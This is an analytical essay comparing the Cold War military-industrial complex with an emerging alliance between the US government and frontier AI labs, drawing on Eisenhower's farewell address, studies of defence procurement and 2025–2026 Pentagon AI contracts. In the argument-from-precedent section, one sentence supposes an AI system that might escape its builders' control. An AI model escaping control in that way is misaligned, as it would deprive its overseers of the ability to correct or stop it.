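# The military-industrial complex as a precedent for an alliance between the US government and frontier AI labs

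## Eisenhower's warning and the argument built on it

In a televised farewell address on 17 January 1961, President Dwight D. Eisenhower gave the name "military-industrial complex" to the American armed forces and the arms industry taken together. He feared that they could gain too much influence over national policy. Later writers widened the term to include the allies of both in government, especially in Congress, so it now usually means a group with a shared interest in military spending. Some writers have begun to apply the idea to artificial intelligence. They expect the US government and the few companies that build the most capable AI models to form a similar lasting alliance, with similar influence over policy.

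Congress funds the Pentagon each year, and the Pentagon is the American arms industry's main buyer. It buys from a small number of prime contractors, which are companies that contract directly with the government and pass part of the work to subcontractors. In fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, the Pentagon committed $445 billion to contracts and all other federal agencies together committed $310 billion. Five companies (Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics) received 30% of the Pentagon's total, with $50.7 billion going to Lockheed Martin alone. For fiscal year 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts' 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026) puts the Pentagon's unclassified contracts at $521 billion, or 64.5% of all federal contract spending.

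The frontier labs, the other side of the comparison, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and perhaps one or two more. They grew with money from private investors and customers, and how much the government matters to them is one of the points in dispute.

### The address of 17 January 1961

Eisenhower, a career soldier who had commanded the Allied forces in Europe, gave his farewell address three days before John F. Kennedy succeeded him. He said the Cold War would last indefinitely and require steady effort more than bursts of sacrifice. He also said that new threats would keep arising and that he would mention only two, which appear one after the other in the National Archives transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*.

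Eisenhower began with the size of the defence establishment. The United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War, he said, because civilian manufacturers could switch to making weapons when a war required it. Now it had a permanent one. Three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and the country spent more each year on military security than the net income of all its corporations. A few days later, Jack Raymond of the *New York Times* found that national security took 59% of the $80.9 billion federal budget, or about $48 billion.

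People who quote the speech often leave out what Eisenhower said next. He said the influence of this establishment reached every city, statehouse and federal office, but added, "We recognize the imperative need for this development." Only after that did he ask the government, in the famous sentence, to keep the military-industrial complex from acquiring "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought".

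Eisenhower did not define "unwarranted" influence, though his warning depends on the term. Generals and weapons engineers know things that presidents and legislators do not, so some influence is proper and even necessary. A workable reading is that influence becomes unwarranted when it moves policy away from what a disinterested judgement of the threat would support. Eisenhower proposed no law or agency to prevent this. He trusted "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry" to make the machinery of defence fit with peaceful methods and goals.

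Eisenhower's other warning was about science. He said that research had become formal and expensive, and that the federal government paid for or directed a growing share of it. He worried that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars, for whom a government contract was already becoming a substitute for curiosity, and that public policy might "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite." The second danger is arguably closer to the AI case than his warning about the arms industry, because officials who want to know what an advanced model can do depend heavily on the people who built it.

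Listeners ran the two warnings together from the start. *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address* (Eaton, 1961), a wire report from the night of the speech, described a single "military-scientific industrial elite". Eisenhower may have partly connected the two himself. When a reporter asked him about the scientific elite at his last press conference, the next day, he complained that missile advertisements in magazines led people to believe the country was working only on weapons.

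Two other passages in the address bear on policy towards a rival. Early on, Eisenhower described the recurring temptation in a crisis to see some "spectacular and costly action" as a miraculous cure, and gave a huge increase in newer weapons as an example. He repeatedly called for balance instead. Towards the end, he called disarmament "with mutual honor and confidence" a continuing imperative, and confessed that he was leaving office disappointed with the progress made on it. War had been avoided, he said, but he could not say that a lasting peace was in sight.

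### The drafting and the missing word

In May 1959, more than a year and a half before his farewell address, Eisenhower told Malcolm Moos, his chief speechwriter and a political scientist, that he wanted to have something to say when he left office. Schlesinger, in *Fifty Years of the Military-Industrial Complex*, adds that he hoped Congress would invite him to speak and was thinking of about ten minutes. The theme came later, after Ralph Williams, who wrote speeches with Moos, listed ideas for the coming State of the Union message on 31 October 1960, including "the problem of militarism". Williams wrote that the country now had a permanent war-based industry, and that generals and admirals who retired early were taking jobs in a "war-based industrial complex" and steering it. He added that the "merchants of death" must not come to dictate national policy.

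Moos liked the idea immediately. The 2024 book *Eisenhower for Our Time* draws on a 1972 interview in which he explained why. Eisenhower's naval aide used to leave aerospace journals in Moos's office, and the number of advertisements from defence firms astounded him. A former graduate student of his was studying the officers who became executives at those firms. As an academic, he also knew how much university research relied on defence money. When Moos showed Eisenhower a draft in November, the president told him, "I think you've got something here."

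It is less certain who put together the exact phrase. *Eisenhower for Our Time* credits Williams, who recalled changing "war-based" to "military". The journalist James Ledbetter, author of a book on the address, found no unambiguous evidence in the drafts, according to the History News Network's *Eisenhower and the Military-Industrial Complex*. In 2010 the Eisenhower Presidential Library released 21 previously unknown drafts, found in the Moos family's boathouse after decades, adding to the eight it already held. The archivist who processed them told the Los Angeles Times, in *Papers shed new light on Eisenhower’s farewell address* (2010), that "military-industrial complex" was in the drafts from the start. That fits Williams's account if he made the change between his October memorandum and the first draft of the speech. The words had also appeared in print before. Ledbetter (2011), in *James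 Ledbetter on 50 Years of the “Military-Industrial Complex”*, traces a similar use to a 1947 *Foreign Affairs* article by the economist Winfield Riefler on industrial output in the Second World War.

According to a well-known story, told by his biographer Geoffrey Perret, Eisenhower meant to say "military-industrial-congressional complex" and struck out "congressional" at the last minute. The best direct testimony comes from the former CIA analyst Melvin Goodman. In *Eisenhower's Neglected Warning*, Goodman (2011) recalls that in the spring of 1961 he was one of a few undergraduates who met the president's brother Milton, who was then president of Johns Hopkins University and had worked closely on the speech. Milton Eisenhower told them that one draft had the longer phrase and that he had asked his brother why it was gone. By this account, the president answered that taking on the military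 and private industry was enough.

The documents do not support this. Ledbetter calls the evidence for any struck third term "essentially nil", because no surviving draft has one and a draft from nearly a month before delivery already has the familiar phrase. The timing also counts against the story. Until late December the plan was to speak before Congress itself, an odd setting for an attack on it, and the seven January drafts in the library's older collection differ only slightly from one another. Goodman's essay also makes mistakes on points that can be checked. It lists the warning about a "spectacular and costly action" among the passages Eisenhower dropped, but the warning is in the delivered text. It says that Eisenhower warned of a "garrison state" in the farewell address, but he used that phrase only on other occasions. None of this rules out a remark between brothers or a lost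 sheet of paper. But the claim that Eisenhower cut the word from the speech rests on a memory, written down fifty years later, of what somebody else said.

The story probably survives because it fits Eisenhower's views. In the memoir he published a few years later, he described military services that were rarely satisfied with their budgets, arms makers who lobbied for more, and communities that pressed their senators and congressmen to keep a local factory or base at full strength. He wrote that together these forces overrode the convictions of responsible officials. That account effectively includes Congress, so the memoir supports the later habit of counting Congress as part of the complex, though the speech does not.

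### What Eisenhower did not claim

Eisenhower did not allege a conspiracy. Moos added "whether sought or unsought" in a late draft so that the speech would not seem to accuse soldiers and manufacturers of plotting against American liberties. In the 1930s a Senate committee under Gerald Nye had already blamed arms makers and bankers, the "merchants of death", for American entry into the First World War. National Review (2011) argues that present-day suspicion of the complex descends from Nye and has only borrowed Eisenhower's prestige. That is largely right about the delivered speech but less so about its drafting, since Williams had used the phrase "merchants of death" in his memorandum. Eisenhower and his helpers kept the idea of a dangerous arms industry but dropped the accusation of deliberate wrongdoing.

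Eisenhower said that "our arms must be mighty," and the disarmament he wanted was mutual. He did not call for the United States to disarm unilaterally or to break up the arms industry. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which an air force association publishes, stresses this point. The magazine has an interest in the matter, but the text of the speech supports its reading.

The third omission, and the most awkward for anyone who wants to use the address as a precedent, is that Eisenhower did not say the complex had already distorted American policy. He spoke of guarding against the *acquisition* of influence and of a "potential" for misplaced power. He was warning of a future danger, and a warning, even from a well-placed witness, does not prove that the danger came about.

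In private he went further. Harold Stassen, an official in his administration, recalled him telling the defence secretary and the military chiefs in December 1954 that if the military and industry leaders "ever team up, they can dictate the whole country." James Killian, his science adviser, repeatedly saw him angered by trade journals that called for bigger weapons to meet a Soviet threat that Killian said they had "conjured up". After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, claims that it was ahead in a "missile gap" pushed him to approve a larger defence budget than he thought necessary.

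His critics saw the warning as hypocritical. He had run the largest peacetime military in American history, its budget was only a little below its Korean War level when he left office, and the nuclear stockpile grew enormously under him. His defenders reply that hostile advisers and legislators constrained him, that his views changed, or that he trusted himself with a military that large but did not trust Kennedy with it. *Eisenhower for Our Time* concludes that he had grown uneasy about the cost. Whatever his motive, he was to some extent both a president captured by the complex and one who judged the Soviet threat to be real and armed against it, and his record shows how hard the two are to tell apart.

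### From Eisenhower to Biden

The speech drew little attention at first, and the *Washington Post* found little in it that was new. Opponents of the Vietnam War made it famous, but they changed its meaning by reading into it the sociologist C. Wright Mills's thesis that political, military and economic elites worked together to keep war going. By 1968 Senator George McGovern was calling the complex the most serious internal threat to the United States. People then applied the phrase to other subjects. Ledbetter lists a prison-industrial complex, a pharmaceutical one, an organic one and a "climate-industrial complex", a term coined by people who deny global warming. Such terms nearly always suggest that profit has overridden reason.

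The most prominent recent version of Eisenhower's warning also came from a departing president. On 15 January 2025, in *'I Want to Warn the Country'*, Biden (2025) quoted Eisenhower on "the disastrous rise of misplaced power" and said he was equally concerned about "the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex". He borrowed the idea loosely, leaving out the Pentagon, although Eisenhower's complex consisted of the armed forces and the arms industry that sold to them. Biden spoke of an oligarchy of the very rich, disinformation, social media companies giving up on fact-checking, and a declining press. When he turned to AI, he asked for safeguards and said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it.

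Biden's address followed Eisenhower's closely in one respect. Each president described a domestic danger and, within a few sentences, endorsed the foreign rivalry that fed it. But Eisenhower later said he regretted the failure to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union, while Biden did not discuss an agreement with China over AI.

Others have brought the warning back to military buying. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, applies it to Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX, newer suppliers that promise cheaper and cleverer weapons than the old prime contractors can build. The piece is hostile to both groups, but it notes that they compete for the same budget and that both could lose influence if they lobby against each other. This rivalry weakens the case for treating them as a single complex.

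### The argument from precedent

The use that people now make of Eisenhower depends on a longer argument than he gave. It concerns restraint, which covers limits on building, deploying or racing for a capability. A government or company may impose such limits on itself, a legislature may enact them, or rivals may agree on them. Eisenhower's attempts to hold down the defence budget were restraint of the self-imposed sort, and the disarmament he regretted would have been restraint by agreement. The argument runs:

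1. During the Cold War a coalition formed in the United States, made up of the armed services, their contractors and their allies in government, with a stake in continued rivalry with the Soviet Union.
2. That coalition moved American policy away from restraint further than the Soviet threat warranted.
3. It did so through identifiable channels, among them jobs for former officials, contracts spread across congressional districts, campaign money, alarming estimates of the enemy and paid expert opinion.
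4. The US government and the frontier labs are now building the same channels.
5. So one should expect similar results: a state-lab coalition, meaning a lasting alliance of government and a few labs in pursuit of AI dominance, will push policy away from restraint further than the danger from a rival warrants.

Each of these could be false, and each would be false for different reasons.

The claim that a coalition existed is perhaps the easiest to accept, but extensive shared business isn't enough to establish it. In 1954 the army and navy chiefs were fighting Eisenhower over their shrinking shares of the budget, which looks more like competition than an alliance. But services competing for shares can still agree that the total should grow, and Williams remembered the air force getting help from its suppliers and from members of Congress whose districts had the contracts. The claim would be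 false if the services, contractors and their legislators regularly accepted smaller total budgets, or arms agreements that took work from them, without a fight. It would also be false if they had no common position on the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that this coalition moved policy too far, which could be wrong in two ways. Perhaps policy would have been much the same without the coalition, because presidents and voters feared the Soviet Union anyway; this is roughly the position of several rival theories of military spending. Or perhaps the coalition did move policy, and the threat justified the move on the evidence available at the time. Hindsight can't settle this second possibility, because an estimate of Soviet strength that later proved too high could have been a fair reading of poor intelligence. The defensible version of the claim is about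 budgets, weapons programmes and arms control, so showing that contractors did not cause the Vietnam War would not refute it. The Hoover Institution notes that there is scant evidence of the arms industry dragging the United States into wars, and that most historians came to reject the idea that it had done so in 1917, though it grants that the broader dangers Eisenhower foresaw have partly come to pass.

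Eisenhower warned of influence "sought or unsought". If influence can arise without anybody intending it, investigators should not expect to find a plot, and the absence of one proves little either way. They have to look at decisions instead. Channels of influence are easy to find. Raymond counted 726 former high-ranking officers on the payrolls of the hundred leading defence contractors in 1961, but the count does not show whether the government bought any weapon it would not have bought otherwise. The claim that such channels changed decisions would be doubtful if legislators without defence plants in their districts voted just as those with them did, or if officials who later joined contractors had made the same decisions as those who never left. Counting every retired general as proof of influence, whatever he did, would make the claim impossible to refute.

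The facts about AI are still changing, and the question is how closely the labs' relationship with government resembles the military-industrial complex. The claim that they are alike requires that the labs depend on government for something they cannot easily get elsewhere, or government on the labs, and that people, money and advice pass between them in ways that reward rivalry. Visits by chief executives to the White House do not count as a channel of this kind. The claim would be false if the labs could lose every federal contract without much harm, or if officials had other sources of expertise as good as the labs' own. It would be weaker if the channels existed but little passed through them. *Common Dreams* notes that the old prime contractors have much stronger ties to Congress than newer military suppliers do, because they have spread jobs over almost every state and district. A frontier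 lab with its staff in a few cities may have the same weakness as the newer suppliers.

The last step is an inference, and it could fail even if everything before it were true. One case is a thin basis for a prediction. If other industries with similar ties to government accepted strict limits on their products, then those ties alone do not produce the result, and something particular to weapons or the Cold War must have contributed. The difference in technology could also matter. Builders of an AI system that might escape their control have a reason to want limits that bomber builders never had, and the arms industry's history cannot settle whether that reason outweighs the gains from a race. The clearest refutation would be binding limits on frontier AI, enacted or agreed with China despite opposition from the labs and the agencies that buy from them.

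## What counts as a complex and how its influence can be measured

To check whether the government and the frontier labs are forming a complex, we need a definition that some alliances would fail to meet, and everyday usage doesn't provide one. The historian Alex Roland, in an essay excerpted in Perlego's *Military-Industrial Complex*, notes that dictionaries give the term two senses. It can mean a nation's armed forces and the industries that supply them, or it can mean those forces and industries regarded as a powerful vested interest with a strong influence on government. In the first sense, every country that makes its own weapons has a complex, whatever its policies. The second sense makes influence part of the definition, so nobody using it could find a complex that lacked influence.

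A usable definition of the military-industrial complex names its members and their shared interest in military spending, and leaves their influence as a question for evidence. *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (Rosen, 1973) lists the core members as professional soldiers, managers and owners of arms firms, high officials whose careers depend on military spending, and legislators whose districts gain from contracts. It places veterans' associations, defence unions and weapons scientists around this core. The theory, as Rosen summarised it, also makes testable claims about what these groups do, namely that they coordinate, outweigh any opposing coalition on defence questions, and need an ideology of international conflict to justify their position.

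### Neighbouring ideas

In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell described a possible future "garrison state" run by "specialists in violence". He had Japan's air war against China in mind and expected bombing to spread the dangers of war to whole populations. A complex can exist without a military takeover, because generals, companies and legislators can all benefit from defence budgets while elected civilians stay in charge, as they did in the United States in 1961.

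C. Wright Mills's *The Power Elite* (1956) is closer to the idea of a military-industrial complex, and Rosen treats it as the origin of the modern theory. But Mills described a single elite that decided the largest national questions, which go far beyond weapons. He also gave Congress a minor role, whereas legislators with arms factories in their districts are central to most accounts of the complex.

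Gordon Adams's iron triangle, from his 1981 book on defence contracting, works on a smaller scale, joining an armed service, the congressional committees that fund it and a contractor. Sean Savage's encyclopedia article *Military-Industrial Complex* explains that a separate triangle can form around each weapon, and gives the B-1 bomber and the Divad anti-aircraft gun as examples. These triangles compete for money, and they amount to a complex only if their members also act together to increase the total.

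Regulatory capture occurs when an agency that should restrain an industry ends up serving it. The idea fits the arms trade poorly, because the Pentagon is mainly the industry's customer rather than its regulator, and because capture can happen without a foreign enemy. AI labs could capture a regulator without selling anything to the armed forces.

| Idea | Who acts | What they want | Evidence that would show it |
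|---|---|---|---|
| Military-industrial complex | Armed forces, arms companies, allied officials and legislators | High military spending over many years | Joint support for larger budgets, even when the threat recedes |
| Garrison state | Soldiers and other specialists in violence | Control of society in the name of defence | Soldiers displacing politicians and business owners as rulers |
| Power elite | Heads of corporations, armed forces and the executive branch | To keep the major decisions in their own hands | One small circle filling the top posts and deciding questions in many fields |
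| Iron triangle | One service, its committees, its contractor | Survival of a particular programme | A programme that continues despite failure or excessive cost |
| Regulatory capture | An industry and its regulator | Rules that suit the industry | Rules that protect existing firms at the public's expense |

Salisbury (2024), in *Beyond the Iron Triangle*, argues that the iron triangle is too rigid a model because the members of the complex and the relations between them keep changing. She finds that universities were unusually influential in the 1980s, large prime contractors dominated in the 2000s, and technology companies gained influence in the 2010s. She also argues that nobody designed the complex, citing its waste and gaps in capability as evidence. If she is right, we should not expect an AI complex to replicate the aircraft industry of 1961.

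### Rival explanations of high spending

The usual explanation for high US military spending is that the country faced a dangerous enemy. *The US Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, argues that the Cold War and North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 made a permanent arms industry "more or less unavoidable" for a country committed to containing Soviet power. The order of events gives this some support, since the official Paul Nitze called for large increases in April 1950 and they came after the invasion. The threat explains less easily why spending remained high after Korea. Spending had fallen sharply after every earlier war, but this time it stayed at about 10% of gross national product, according to James Kurth's encyclopedia article. A defender of the threat explanation would reply that the Cold War, unlike the earlier wars, had not ended.

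Rivalry among the armed services can explain some weapons programmes with little reference to industry. Each service wants a mission and the money that comes with it, and the missions overlap. The navy's Polaris missile is an example. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy*, the navy first joined the army's Jupiter missile programme, which helped it get money from Congress for a submarine project. Jupiter's liquid fuel proved impractical in a submarine. In November 1956 Admiral Arleigh Burke argued for a separate solid-fuelled missile because an enemy could not easily destroy missiles carried by submarines. The navy won despite strong air force opposition. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Removing the Pentagon's Perverse Budget Incentives* counts Polaris as a worthwhile result of the rivalry, since land-based missiles later became vulnerable. The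 weapon was sensible to build even though the navy's motives were partly selfish.

Another explanation is that legislators supported defence spending because it kept local factories open, and would have supported almost any other federal spending that did the same. Senators Stuart Symington of Missouri and Henry Jackson of Washington were two of the loudest Democratic critics of Eisenhower's defence budgets. Savage notes that both states had large aircraft makers, including Boeing in Washington. Huston reports in *The Military-Industrial Complex* that defence money reached 363 of the 435 congressional districts by fiscal year 1969.

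Ideology alone could also have produced high military spending. If voters and officials sincerely believed that communism was expanding everywhere, they would have paid for a large military even if no company had profited. Supporters of the complex theory answer that the spending partly created the belief. Rosen found that some of them thought the complex deliberately deceived the public, while others thought its members sincerely mistook their own interest for the nation's. Eisenhower leaned towards the second view. Huston quotes him telling reporters that some misuse of power could come about "unwittingly".

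These explanations only partly compete with the theory of a military-industrial complex. The theory already includes service ambition and local jobs among the motives of the complex's members, and these motives become evidence for it when the services, firms and legislators support one another. The threat explanation competes with the theory directly, as does ideology if the beliefs arose independently of the money.

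### Unwarranted influence as a counterfactual

Judging whether influence was unwarranted requires comparing the policy a government adopted with policies it did not adopt. Suppose a government buys 1,000 missiles. A disinterested panel with the same intelligence reports would have recommended 700. Without pressure from the services and their contractors, the government would have bought 800. It bought 300 too many, but this coalition accounts for only 200, and something else, perhaps public fear, accounts for the other 100. If the panel would instead have recommended 1,000, the coalition had just as much influence but used it to bring policy closer to a sound judgement. The navy may have done roughly this with Polaris.

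Nobody can look up either figure in this comparison, 700 or 800. The United States has had a permanent arms industry since the early 1950s, so there is no recent American government without one to compare. Disinterested judges are also scarce, because the people who know most about an enemy's weapons often work for the military services that want weapons to counter them. Even disinterested judges can disagree, since one may be willing to spend much more than another to guard against an unlikely war.

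Statistical comparisons can mislead because influence between defence contracts and hawkish votes can run in either direction. Companies may build plants where legislators already favour a strong defence, and legislators from contractors' states often seek seats on the armed services committees. Controlling for legislators' beliefs can also hide a contract's effect. If a contract makes a senator more alarmed about the enemy, and that alarm leads to the vote, a researcher who compares only equally alarmed senators will wrongly find that contracts make no difference.

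### Attempts to test the theory

When Rosen prepared his volume, a computerised search of the *American Political Science Review* for 1956 to 1970 had found no article that used the term "military-industrial complex". His contributors tried to replace polemic with tests of individual claims. One study of stock market averages during the de-escalation of the Vietnam War found that investors expected peace to raise profits, which counts against the crude view that business wanted the war. Others found that military contracts were not unusually profitable and that most large corporations got less than half of their sales from them. The finding hardest to reconcile with the idea of a complex was that members of Congress from defence-dependent districts were not significantly more hawkish than the rest.

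Rosen nevertheless concluded that Mills's essential propositions held up, though not the conspiracy theories that some of Mills's followers built on them. He reasoned that the complex worked less through lobbying than through exaggerated perceptions of the enemy, which spread far beyond the districts that profited. This may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a failed prediction about Congress now fits it as well as a successful one. Supporting it would require separate evidence that people with a stake in military spending come to see larger threats than comparable people without one. Several of his own contributors, among them Jerome Slater and Terry Nardin, doubted that the concept was useful at all.

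In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement*, the political scientist James Kurth (1972) examined when contracts arrive and described a pattern he named the "follow-on imperative". When a company nears the end of a production run and its workers and machines will soon be idle, the government orders a new system, usually a variation on the last one. According to Rosen's summary, the decisive moment comes when a project moves from development to production, and projects pass this point with little resistance when major production lines are idle and somebody can supply a strategic reason.

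The strength of this approach is that earlier orders mostly determine when a production line empties. The Soviet Union did not time its missile programmes to Lockheed's production schedule, so the Soviet threat alone can't easily explain a regular match between empty lines and new contracts. The match isn't conclusive, though. A line may empty because its planned replacement is ready, and a disinterested planner might also pay to keep a skilled workforce together, since rebuilding one in a crisis is slow.

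Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, compared the follow-on imperative with strategic, bureaucratic and electoral explanations for the main weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. He added a "bail-out imperative", under which the government supports weapons makers in trouble. The two imperatives helped explain many of the decisions, but they did not easily fit the programme for MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets. Strategy and bureaucratic politics explained that programme better, and Kurth concluded that no single theory was enough. In his later encyclopedia article, he reported that most procurement analysts accepted that there was substantial evidence for the follow-on pattern from the 1960s to the 1980s, but that the pattern was weaker after the Cold War, when the government let the aircraft maker Grumman go out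 of business. Like the Hoover Institution, he found little evidence that the complex pushed the country into wars. The services wanted new weapons, but the army and the Marines were usually reluctant to go to war.

Rebecca Thorpe developed a better measure of how defence money influences Congress. In UW Today's *Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book "The American Warfare State"* (2014), she notes that hundreds of case studies show legislators fighting for local weapons programmes, yet most statistical studies find no systematic effect of defence money on their support for military spending. She built a dataset of where the major military industries were located and how diverse each local economy was, because a defence plant matters far more in a remote town with no other employers than in a city with many. She found that the most consistent supporters of military spending and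 war were over-represented in the places that relied most heavily on defence. Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* therefore treats Eisenhower's fear of excessive spending as justified but his reasoning as too simple to explain how Congress behaves.

Every member of Congress faces the same foreign enemy, so the threat can't explain a difference between districts. Local opinion could, if remote towns with one large employer are also more hawkish for other reasons, and a convincing test has to separate that from the effect of defence money. Comparing districts also reveals little about the total effect. Defence money went to five districts in six, so it may have shifted the whole House towards higher spending, which a comparison between members would miss. Thorpe's result therefore establishes that defence money influenced an important minority of legislators, but not how much it increased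 the defence budget.

### The Soviet Union and a country with an undisputed threat

By the definition above, the Soviet Union had a complex even though it had no private arms makers, shareholders or competitive elections. In Rosen's summary, the careers of officers, managers of state arms plants and their allies in the ministries and the Communist Party depended on military production, and these groups coordinated their political influence. Defence needs gave heavy industry as a whole a favourable share of the country's resources. As in the United States, civilian leaders kept the final say.

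This rules out private profit as a requirement for a complex. Ambition, budgets and status can give managers the same stake in rivalry that dividends give shareholders. Salisbury reasonably warns that the American pattern will fit less well where the state controls industry or leaders do not face elections, and the iron triangle in particular has no obvious Soviet counterpart, because there was no independent legislature. For AI, this implies that nationalising a lab, or building a government one, would not by itself prevent a complex from forming.

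The Soviet case also makes the counterfactual harder to establish. Theorists of the complex believed that hawks on each side helped those on the other, since every new American bomber gave the Soviets a reason to build one. If so, a disinterested analyst in 1970 could have correctly judged the Soviet threat to be severe even though American purchases had helped to create it.

A country could have the same companies, the same retired generals on their boards and the same plants spread over many districts, but also a neighbour that everybody, including the peace movement, agrees is about to invade. That country would have a complex, because the members and their shared interest are there. The complex may have no unwarranted influence over the size of the budget, since a disinterested panel would arm too. But agreement on the threat doesn't settle which weapons to buy. Huston asks whether a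 country builds a bomber because its strategy requires one, or builds it to satisfy some group and then writes a strategy that includes it. The imagined country could make that mistake even though its enemy was real, and the wasted money would weaken its defence. The harder test would come if the neighbour disarmed. An arsenal that had grown because of the threat should then shrink, which is why the fall in American military spending after 1989 bears on the theory.

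### A checklist for a state-lab coalition

1. There are identifiable members on both sides: particular agencies, more than one frontier lab, and allies in Congress or the White House.
2. Government and labs each depend on the other for something they could not easily replace, such as money, legal permission, computing power or expertise.
3. The members would lose revenue, budgets or careers if rivalry with China eased or if governments agreed to limit AI. Private profit is one such stake, but the Soviet case shows that it is not the only one.
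4. They coordinate, so that agencies defend the labs' interests and labs support the agencies' requests. Separate lobbying for separate ends does not count.
5. The alliance lasts through changes of president, turnover among the companies and periods when the rival looks less dangerous.
6. On AI policy the members usually prevail over organised opponents. Rosen's version of the theory allows for defeats when the opposition is fully mobilised, so a single lost vote would not disqualify them.
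7. Decisions follow the members' needs more closely than they follow evidence about the rival. A contract that arrives when a lab is short of money, with no new intelligence about China to explain it, would be the nearest equivalent to an order that refills an empty assembly line.

The first five features would make the alliance a complex, and the sixth would make it a powerful one. Its influence would be unwarranted only if it also had the seventh feature and there were some reason to think that a disinterested judge would have decided differently.

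## What binds the US government and the AI labs together

By December 2026, Pentagon contracts, a voluntary safety accord and a White House task force linked the US government and the frontier labs. A complex needs identifiable members on both sides, and here they are easy to name. It is harder to establish whether the two sides depend on each other, because much more is public about their promises than about how much money changed hands or what either would lose if the arrangement ended.

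### What the Pentagon bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which brings AI into the armed forces, announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk’s xAI*. The government may spend far less, but even the full $800 million for all four agreements would be about what Lockheed Martin received from the Pentagon every six days in fiscal year 2024.

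For more than a year, the public knew little about what the labs had agreed to do. The news site The Intercept then sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes them. The site is hostile to military AI and has a separate copyright suit against OpenAI, and the government blacked out much of the text, but the papers still show that the labs sold more than software. All four accepted a clause that let the Pentagon brief them on its missions, the threats it saw and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the labs would comment on those plans, report on how their models performed and predict where the technology was heading. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

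The labs also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models and to talk through simulated crises with officials in tabletop exercises. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts tend to stress dangers that suit them, such as an arms race. She wants independent assessors instead. Her objection resembles Eisenhower's worry about a scientific elite. The papers list what the labs agreed to deliver, but nobody has yet shown that a briefing changed an official's decision.

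In February 2026 OpenAI extended its agreement to classified networks and promised to place engineers with military units, including the combatant commands that direct American operations around the world. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight." The papers on Google and xAI include no such section, but the documents on their classified work, which The Intercept was still waiting for, may include one.

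The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract that called for special "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that would seldom decline a request. OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft, and the Pentagon says that no active contract contains it. A government lawyer confirmed to the site that the document was the signed version, then hours later told it to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI signed a paper on 6 February accepting a contract version with the same number as the disputed one, but neither side had produced the text it considers final when the article appeared. The episode is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

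Most military staff use the labs' models through GenAI.mil, a platform that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, while a dispute over limits on military use kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users in June, according to Constantin (2026), *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. By late September, more than 2 million people had used it in a single week, according to Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Because one figure is daily and the other weekly, they don't show how much use grew over the summer.

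The Pentagon may also be able to do without GenAI.mil despite using it heavily, since the platform handles unclassified work such as planning documents and travel forms. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's account that a private Claude subscription did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not run agents or connect to an inbox.

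On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with tech companies to put AI on its classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven companies that day. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* and TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* both list eight, which is probably right: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are frontier labs. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the secure cloud services on which models run. Nvidia provides open models that the Pentagon can inspect and modify. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model. The Pentagon said it would put the tools to "lawful operational use", which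 leaves most of the limits to the law and to whatever each company negotiated.

### From prototype to production

The 2025 deals are other transaction agreements. These let the Pentagon avoid most of the standard rules for federal contracts, and officials negotiate the terms of each one separately, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, explains in GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). They can attract companies that have never worked for the military, but they give officials less oversight of costs. A product moves from prototype to mass purchase in these steps:

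1. The Pentagon describes a problem and chooses one or more companies to build a prototype.
2. The agreement they sign may already provide for a later production deal with the same companies.
3. The companies build and test the prototype, and officials decide whether it succeeded.
4. If it did, and if officials chose the companies competitively at the start, the Pentagon may award the production deal without another competition, under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*.
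5. The production deal can be another transaction agreement or a standard contract. If it is another transaction agreement and the expected cost exceeds $100 million, a designated senior official has to approve it on grounds set out in the U.S. Code. Since a change in December 2024, one prototype can lead to several separate production awards.

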